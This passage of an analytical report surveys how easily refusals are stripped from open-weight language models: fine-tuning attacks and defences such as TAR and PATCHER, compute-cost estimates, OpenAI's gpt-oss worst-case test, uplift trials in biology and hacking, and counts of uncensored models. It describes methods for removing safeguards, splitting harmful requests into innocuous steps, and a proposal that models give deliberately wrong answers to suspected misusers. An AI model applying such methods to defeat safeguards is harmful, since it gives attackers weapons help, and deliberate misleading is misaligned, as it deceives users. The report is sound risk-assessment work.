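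Part of that gap may come from measuring one figure in examples and the other in steps. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make about 310 steps, which is close to what the outside testers found. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the drop look larger than the original wording supports.

Their own experiments are better evidence, because they attacked many models in the same way. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, five of which had special defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, software tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general test by more than a tenth. They graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

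Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from the model not following the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

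Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences, including Chen and colleagues' SDD, and applied each to three models. SDD trains a model to respond to harmful questions with good answers to something else, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about killing a person. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning the model away from these answers wrecks its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average with SDD and with each of three other defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the three models. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. The remaining two defences badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

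Hossain and colleagues used default settings from the original papers, which may not suit every model, but they also tuned two of the defences. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, the tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no version of either defence got the score below 0.82.

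So these defences work against someone who barely tries. That has some value, because Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. But a person who holds the weights and wants harmful help has no reason to use only 2% harmful data.

*Deep Ignorance* mentions two earlier outside tests in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and reduced fluency. The critical papers are not fully independent of one another, though, because Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the survey of open problems.

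### Defences from 2026

The obvious response to these failures is to simulate stronger attacks during training. TAR makes this expensive because it runs a new simulated attack for every adjustment of the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long simulated attack, of 300 steps in the main version, and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses that change for the next 1,000 adjustments, while minimizing

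α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the model's error on a set of safe responses. The developer sets α, a number between 0 and 1, to decide how much weight goes to safety after the attack and how much to safety before it. The whole process took about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the attack and the defence ran in parallel.

The PATCHER paper tests its method mainly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using attacks of 2,000 steps. When the attacker's examples resembled the ones used in the simulations, 18% to 27% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the benchmark, compared with 39% to 59% for ordinary safety training. With unfamiliar examples, success rates varied much more, from 16% to 71%.

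This is a real improvement, and unlike TAR's best results it concerns refusals. But it comes from the developers' own tests, and outsiders have repeatedly failed to reproduce results of that kind. The standard attack was also fairly weak, since only 200 of its 1,000 examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. The protection weakened as the attacker used more examples. In the same experiments TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, with 80% to 94% of requests succeeding after the standard attack, which suggests that these rankings depend heavily on the setup.

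Attacks that need no fine-tuning also defeat some of these defences. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, success rates rose from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion with three other models. The first paper also proposes a way to train models against these attacks, but this training lowered success rates by only 10% to 20%.

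### Steps, dollars and model size

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that a fine-tuning attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The paper also says it is not yet clear whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

A rough calculation agrees. Fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so

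computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The estimates below assume a rented processor that costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. For studies that don't report a token count, the estimates assume 500 tokens per example, and those for TAR also assume 32 examples per step.

| Safeguard | Model size (parameters) | Length of attack | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
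| Ordinary refusals | Several models | 100 examples | Safety training undone | Cents |
| PATCHER (refusals) | 1.5 billion | 2,000 steps | 18% to 27% of harmful requests succeeded | About 10 cents |
| TAR (knowledge) | 8 billion | 500 steps | Mostly held in the developers' tests | About $1 |
| Filtering (knowledge) | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | Mostly held | About $26 |

Where a defence held, the figure is a minimum, because the attacker would have had to continue for longer. RAND's amateur, with up to $1,000, could still pay for every attack in the table many times over. All the figures are far below the $20,000 that the worked example assumed for durable refusals. On the same assumptions, the computing to train the filtered model from scratch would cost about $47,000. The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning that the model resisted would cost less than a thousandth of this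 training-cost ceiling.

The models that could do the most damage are much bigger than these, but limited evidence suggests that their refusals are no harder to remove, and so that the figures in the table are not too pessimistic. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters on just 64 harmful examples. The 70-billion model scored 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for its eight-billion counterpart, and the 32-billion model scored 0.86, compared with 0.81. Some of the difference may be because bigger models give better answers once they comply.

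Each token costs more on a larger model. The attack of 300 million tokens would cost about $3,750 on a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token, which is beyond the amateur's budget but trivial for a criminal group. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so attacking them would cost less. Size is probably more of a technical obstacle than a financial one, because a model this large does not fit on one processor and the attacker has to run many together.

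An attacker needs training data as well as computing power. A hundred harmful questions and answers are easy to collect, and researchers have published sets of them, so data can hardly be an obstacle to removing a refusal. Data may matter more to someone who wants to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open how much of a bottleneck it is.

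### A rich attacker: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Most of these experiments involve small budgets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with a much larger budget. It reports the test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

The hypothetical attacker knows machine learning well, has strong training infrastructure, can collect specialist data on harmful subjects and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but cannot train a model of this quality from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own staff's methods and the training software it uses for its commercial models.

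Wallace and colleagues needed only mild adjustment of the training settings to cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its general abilities. They then spent most of their effort making the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using web browsing and specially collected data.

This second effort brought limited gains. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge, but lower on the other in-house biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests run by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological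 threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also performed worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way as their own, so if anything their comparison overstated the danger of releasing it. But their conclusion that the release would add little danger applies to a model from August 2025. Refusals are probably also easy to remove from stronger models, which may be more dangerous without them.

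OpenAI had also reduced the biology in the training data, cutting several datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Partial filtering therefore seems to achieve very little, unlike the near-complete filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

The test is best read as an upper limit on what organized criminal groups could do. A seven-figure budget is at or above the most that RAND gives a crime syndicate for an operation, and few such groups can have engineers as skilled as OpenAI's. But a group would need that much money only to add new skills to the model after removing its refusals, and OpenAI's own attempt to add skills produced only modest gains. A million dollars would pay for the longest attack in the table above about 38,000 times, so computing costs will not stop a group with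 that much to spend unless defences become thousands of times more expensive to break.

A state program that has specialist staff but cannot train a leading model of its own fits the description better. The quality of the model would be its limit, as it was for OpenAI.

gpt-oss had extensive safety training but no defence of the TAR or PATCHER type, so the test cannot show how long such a defence would have held up against the same team. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that, as of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported any test of this kind before release.

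### Skill, and AI agents as a substitute for it

The main weakness of all these experiments, as evidence about who would be stopped, is that the attackers were machine-learning researchers. The cost of removal to a real attacker is more like

removal cost = computing + data + skilled work

The experiments measure the computing needed to remove refusals but provide very little information about the skilled work, which may well be the largest part of the effort for an opportunist. None of them compares what a novice, a programmer and a specialist achieve against the same model. Wallace and colleagues assume the attacker has expertise, and Hossain and colleagues look for the worst that any attacker could do.

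Suppose an attack on a defended model needs $26 of computing and 40 hours of work by an engineer who charges $75 an hour. The total is $3,026, which is too much for RAND's amateur, and almost all of it is labour. If the developer makes the attack ten times longer, the computing costs only $234 more. If the longer attack also takes the engineer another 40 hours to get right, that adds $3,000 in labour. Defences may therefore protect people mainly by taking more of an engineer's time to break, which a count of steps does not measure.

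There are hints that unskilled attackers do run into trouble. When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings only for the harmfulness of the answers, ignoring the model's abilities, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to everything but is of little use. A specialist would notice the damage and try other settings, but a novice might not, particularly if he was asking about a subject he did not understand. A defence that makes this outcome more common could therefore stop unskilled attackers even if researchers routinely break it. The published tests would not detect this effect because they discard such failures.

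However, software can already supply part of the skill. Hossain and colleagues used a program to search through 40 settings automatically, rather than relying on an expert to choose them. Once someone has worked out a reliable attack on a particular model, others need much less skill to repeat it.

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, could reduce the skill required much further, because fine-tuning a model is ordinary programming work. In the invented example, if an agent did the engineer's job for $100 in fees, the total cost would fall from $3,026 to $126. An amateur could afford that, so the developer's existing defence would no longer stop the people it used to stop.

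The experiments described here do not show how far agents can already do this, because none of them had an agent do the tampering on behalf of an unskilled person. A hosted agent may refuse to help strip another model's safeguards, and its provider can monitor the account. But most fine-tuning is legitimate, so an attacker can describe the job as something harmless, and the provider or agent may not be able to tell otherwise from the files alone. An agent running on an open-weight model has no provider monitoring it, though the attacker may first have to get past that model's refusals.

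An inexpensive trial could settle much of this. Researchers could give the same defended model, $1,000 and two weeks to novices, novices with a coding agent, and professional engineers, using a harmless stand-in for the forbidden subject. They would count how many people in each group ended up with a model that complied and still worked. If the novices mostly failed but those with agents mostly succeeded, durable refusals would not stay useful for long. If both groups of novices failed, a defence that costs a researcher $26 to attack might still stop most opportunists from removing refusals themselves.

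## Trials of what people gain from a model's help

Sceptics of durable refusals assume that people who cannot remove a refusal could not do much damage even with a model's help. Researchers test this with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a difficult task with a model and others without one. If both groups do equally well, a durable refusal withholds nothing useful from people like them.

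### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups, so that neither group is likely to start out more capable. The control group can use the internet but not a language model, while the other group can use both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares its models with the internet because it is the easiest alternative for people to access.

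Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials use substitute tasks. Participants may write a plan, answer expert-level questions or do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The choice of task matters because a model can help someone write a good plan that they could not carry out.

Early trials found no significant benefit from using a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one in which RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model from 2023. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). A small trial with OpenAI's GPT-4 also found no significant effect. Both trials used models that are now very old, and trials this small can easily miss a real effect.

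### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and no task used the product of another, so nobody produced anything dangerous.

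The 77 people in the model group could use any of the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025. The safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous answers, were off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

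The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

This result is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

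The model group did better on partial results. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals range from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

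Suppose 1,000 similar novices attempted the core sequence. At the control group's rate of 6.6%, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone. With a model, the central estimate is 87 successes, and the interval is 46 to 155. On the central estimate, a refusal that nobody could get around would prevent about 21 successes, because the other 66 people would have succeeded without the model. These figures treat the 6.6% as exact, although only five people in the control group succeeded. They also leave out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together, which the trial did not require.

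Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more worrying conclusion from internal studies at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models also outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. But people who succeed with a model did not necessarily need it, as the five successes in Hong and colleagues' control group show.

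### Novices with written problems

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and UC Berkeley, found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. (This Zhang is not the author of the taxonomy of attackers.) Novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks under one condition or the other. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

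The novices' accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), a ratio that slightly overstates the gain in accuracy. The novices with models also beat experts without models on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

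Only one problem set showed no advantage for the model group, which scored 0.53 to the control group's 0.58. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that finding it would have been the models' main contribution. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

The two trials are consistent with each other. Answering a written question takes information, which a model can supply directly, but growing cells also takes practice and skilled observation. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows technique better than text does. An attacker also has to get every necessary step right. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice was unlikely to notice.

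*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work, because they measure different things. The laboratory result is closer to what matters for a would-be attacker. The written result shows how much information a refusal could withhold, which would matter more if attackers had another person or a machine do the manual work.

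Developers have mostly relied on written tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so the help it received was unusually close to what an attacker would get from a stripped model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These precautions do not mean the companies had shown that novices could build weapons.

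### Novices in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks need no manual skill, so a model could plausibly help more with them. RAND tested this for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 by giving 157 people of varying skill three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use chatbots based on leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

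Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest one, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with a model, and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, so part of the benefit may have been the confidence to keep going.

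Che, Poveda and colleagues write in *Script Kiddie Uplift* that unskilled attackers stand to gain the most from AI-assisted coding. They built eight attack tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically attempt with few resources.

RAND's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck. The year before, people with some cybersecurity background had failed the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

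This test had no human participants, and its targets were vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. Even so, it greatly weakens the claim that unskilled people are harmless even with help, at least for cyberattacks. An opportunist who can install such an agent no longer needs to understand what it does. Zhang's work on attacker profiles cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by six months to a year. If that holds, people should be able to download models with similar abilities by spring 2027, and opportunists would then lose something valuable if those models refused to help them.

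### Whether refusals got in the way

Most of these volunteers used hosted models with ordinary refusals. In the written biology trial, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Scale AI's *llm novice uplift* likewise concludes that refusals did not meaningfully limit access to most of the relevant information.

The 89.6% figure probably overstates how easy it was. Zhang and colleagues relied largely on software to search participants' written responses for signs of difficulty, so someone who had trouble but did not mention it would count as having none. Some participants had experience in prompt engineering or in testing models for weaknesses, which an ordinary opportunist would lack. A model may also be less likely to refuse a set exam question than an open request for help with a weapon.

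RAND's participants ran into refusals more often. Half of those with models had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half, or about one in five people with a model, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues describe the effect of the refusals as a loss of efficiency.

None of these people had to fine-tune a model, because they could reword their requests. Jailbreaking is the easiest way for novices like these to get help, and refusals that resist fine-tuning would stop them only if developers also made it much harder to bypass refusals by rewording.

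Some requests give a model no good reason to refuse. Che and colleagues divided each attack into harmless-looking steps to test whether models would help with them one at a time. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, notes that scripts and emails useful for hacking closely resemble ordinary ones, which makes safeguards difficult to design. Refusals strict enough to block every step would also block a lot of legitimate programming.

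Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers deter people better than refusals do, since a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Wrong answers could therefore keep some users from switching to another source. But a model that gives wrong answers to people suspected of misuse would also mislead honest researchers, and an attacker with a second model could compare the answers.

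### Who gains most

If skilled teams gain more from a model's help than novices do, stopping novices solves only part of the problem, because skilled teams are the most able to remove a durable refusal. Anthropic has become steadily less confident that its models cannot help such teams. According to Zhang's work on attacker profiles, the company could not rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

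In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross the company's threshold for novel ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It also stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is Anthropic's overall judgement, not the result of a single trial, and "well-resourced" could describe anything from a rich terrorist group to a government.

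The trials behind such judgements had mixed results. Anthropic ran two biology trials of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the results, describes the participants in Anthropic's uplift trials as PhD-level biologists without expertise in weapons. In one trial, according to a companion set of notes, *Section 2*, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a laboratory protocol, and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than with Opus 4.6, which suggests that chance differences between participants affected the scores considerably. In the other trial, no plan was both credible and greatly improved by the model.

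Outside notes on the Mythos 5 card, *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, report a stronger result from a later planning exercise, where teams of generalist biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists. If that result holds up, a group with money but no weapons experts could use a model to replace some of the missing expertise. Some critics think Anthropic's tests still understate what its models can do. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that human participants in one biology task had two to ten times the resources the model received.

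A large hacking competition suggests that more skilled hackers benefit more from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The organizers did not assign the agents at random, so the elite teams that chose them may have differed from the others in other ways. RAND's trial found larger gains for novices, but its tasks and chatbots were simpler.

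Part of the disagreement arises because gains can be measured in relative or absolute terms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that state programs may receive less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could have more absolute effect when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. In a hypothetical example, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, and a skilled team's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance quadruples while the team's rises by half, but the team's gain in percentage points is about 33 times as large.

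With 1,000 such novices and 50 such teams, the model adds three expected successes among the novices and five among the teams. Durable refusals that stopped every novice but no team would prevent at most three of these eight added successes. They would prevent a smaller share of the added harm if a skilled team's attack did more damage than a novice's.

This comparison treats skill as a single quality, but a trained biologist, like the radicalized researcher in Zhang's work on attacker profiles, may not know how to fine-tune a model. Such a person can still recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason experts get more from models than novices do. The case for durable refusals is strongest for this kind of actor. But none of the biology trials described here compares trained biologists with and without a model in a physical laboratory,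 and the PhD-level participants who used Mythos Preview still failed to write a complete protocol.

### Newer models and real attackers

The physical trial is now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated it with later models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, which again tested written plans. Beam's developers gave ten novices Beam and another ten Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and asked each person to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the Kimi K3 average came entirely from two people.

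The developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Their trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no group working without a model, and ten people are too few to measure rare successes. If one novice in four could make progress with Beam, about a quarter of ten-person groups would include at most one such person. Comparing the two models does help show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people can already download, and the result gives no sign that it would.

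Volunteers also differ from attackers, and repeating the trials with newer models would not change that. The participants in the laboratory trial had no wish to harm anyone. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, and half were studying or had studied a biological science. Someone planning mass murder might work much harder, but he would also have to work in secret and buy his own equipment. People on criminal forums do have harmful intent, and many report little benefit from models, but their reports are mostly about fraud and hacking.

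Participants also had less time than the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who may keep trying for a year. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), and participants could not study the subject at home. More time would probably raise the success rate in both groups. It might also widen the gap between them, because the people with models had already got further through most of the steps when the trial ended.

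## Counts of unrestricted models already available

Refusals that resist fine-tuning do little to stop someone who can get the same help from another model. Thousands of models with weak or missing refusals are already free to download, but many are small, old or copies of one another. A malicious actor can use one in place of a protected model only if it is capable enough for the task and the actor is able to run it.

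### Tracing a model through its relatives

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of unrestricted models. The researchers searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, which held about 700,000 language models in June 2024. Installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so one machine would need more than 13 years just to install them all for testing. The models' web pages can't replace testing, because many don't say whether the model refuses any requests.

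Lin and colleagues instead used each model's parent models and training data to infer whether it would refuse harmful requests. Most people who publish a model have fine-tuned an existing one, merged several, or compressed one to run on a smaller computer, and the model's page often names the parent models and the training data. One page in the study didn't mention refusals but listed a dataset of harmful answers, so the model probably complied with harmful requests.

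The researchers turned these links into a graph, with models and datasets as points and lines of descent as arrows. They then trained a neural network to work out each point's label from its neighbours. For a point v, it calculates

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

where h(u) is a list of numbers summarizing the page of neighbour u, W is a table of learned weights, and α(v,u) is a learned measure of how much u matters for v. A second step uses h′(v) to classify v as censored or uncensored. The network learned from 1,218 models of each kind and 171 datasets, all labelled from their descriptions.

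Researchers classified 11,598 of 17,104 models (68%) as uncensored. They had found most of the 17,104 by searching for terms such as "uncensored", so the 68% is not an estimate for models in general.

The network's predictions matched about 99% of the labels it had not seen in training. Because those labels came from descriptions, Lin and colleagues also tested a sample of the models with 55 harmful requests. They picked 12 at random for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, and added the models these were made from. The resulting 84 models classified as uncensored answered 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 censored models.

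Lin and colleagues say this test confirmed that all 84 models were uncensored. That is a generous reading, because the models still refused almost a third of the requests, though only 11% of those about malware. Only 48 of the 84 were chosen at random, which is too few to rule out an error rate of about 6%.

The four methods contribute very differently to the total.

| How people made the model | Models found | Requests answered by the parent models | Requests answered by the new models |
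|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Editing the weights directly | 548 | 13% | 68% |
| Merging models | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Compressing a model | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |

Only the first two methods substantially reduce refusals. About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of models that already complied, so there are far fewer distinct alternatives than the total suggests.

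### Why downloads are not attackers

The models in the study were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. Twenty-five had more than a million downloads. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million, but it is a base model that its developer released without training it to refuse. Four others in the top ten, all from 2021 or 2022, are also base models. These five account for about 50 million downloads, or 28% of the total, and none of them is a stripped model. The smallest of the five has only 125 million parameters and would be almost useless for planning an attack.

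In *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), the security company ThreatDown gives a newer figure that fits stripped models better. It says its researchers found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", and that people had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown relied on labels that uploaders chose, and it benefits from alarming numbers because it sells protection against cybercrime.

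Neither total shows how many people downloaded the models, let alone how many meant harm. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so a server that fetches a model at every restart adds to the count each time. Hobbyists may also try a dozen versions before keeping one. If each user accounted for 20 of ThreatDown's downloads and one user in 10,000 planned a serious crime, there would be 110 such people. With five downloads per user and one user in 100 planning such a crime, the same downloads would imply 44,000.

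The models' descriptions suggest that most users want something other than weapons or hacking. Lin and colleagues found erotic role-play in the descriptions of 3,446 models and offensive cybersecurity in 413, less than 4% of the total. Their ten categories of use do not include chemical or biological weapons.

The study also looked for services built on these models. Of 853 web applications advertised as uncensored, 188 seemed to offer uncensored text, and the study identified the underlying models for 65. Fifty-two of those used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Role-play was again the most common service, offered by 37, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it supplied prompts about child sexual abuse. Harm of that kind does not require a leading model, so durable refusals in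 future models would do little to prevent it.

Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models by name. Twenty promoted a service, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one at home. The search would have missed sellers who hide which model they use. The count also doesn't measure what criminals buy, because listings are offers rather than sales.

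### More than a thousand suppliers

Since one published copy is enough to undo a durable refusal, the number of suppliers matters more than the number of downloads. A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found that at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts had published a model with its refusals removed between January 2024 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 61% had published only one. Together, the 1,055 accounts produced 3,471 original models, which they and others repackaged into 8,164 compressed copies. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

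Taking down the originals has little effect once copies exist. Hugging Face no longer hosts an account that had published 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues had already found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other sites.

Supplying unrestricted models also takes less skill than it did. Until late 2025, removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command, and production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338. This fits the earlier worry that opportunists need only one competent person to automate the work. Durable refusals that broke such tools could stop many of these suppliers until somebody wrote a better tool.

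The extra supply does not seem to have driven use, however. 10a Labs also found that new applications using uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of the growth came before the new tool, when software for running models at home was becoming easier to use. Users apparently already had enough uncensored models. If so, preventing one more matters only if it would have been clearly better than the rest.

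### How good the substitutes are

People most often remove refusals from small models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the modified models had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop or a home graphics card. The best open-weight models are about a hundred times larger, and researchers usually use those to measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

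Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months. The gap was eight points on that score, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at about three months.

For cyberattacks the lag appears to be longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier hosted ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

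CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall abilities similar to those of a model six months older. Later, in October 2026, Epoch published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The three groups used different tests, so the higher number does not necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

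All these figures give the age of the hosted model that an open-weight one has just matched, so they do not predict how long it will take to match today's best. On another index of general ability, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a hosted model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best hosted model by then scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two hosted models made in April 2026. The lag would also be longer than it looks if open-weight developers tune their models to well-known tests.

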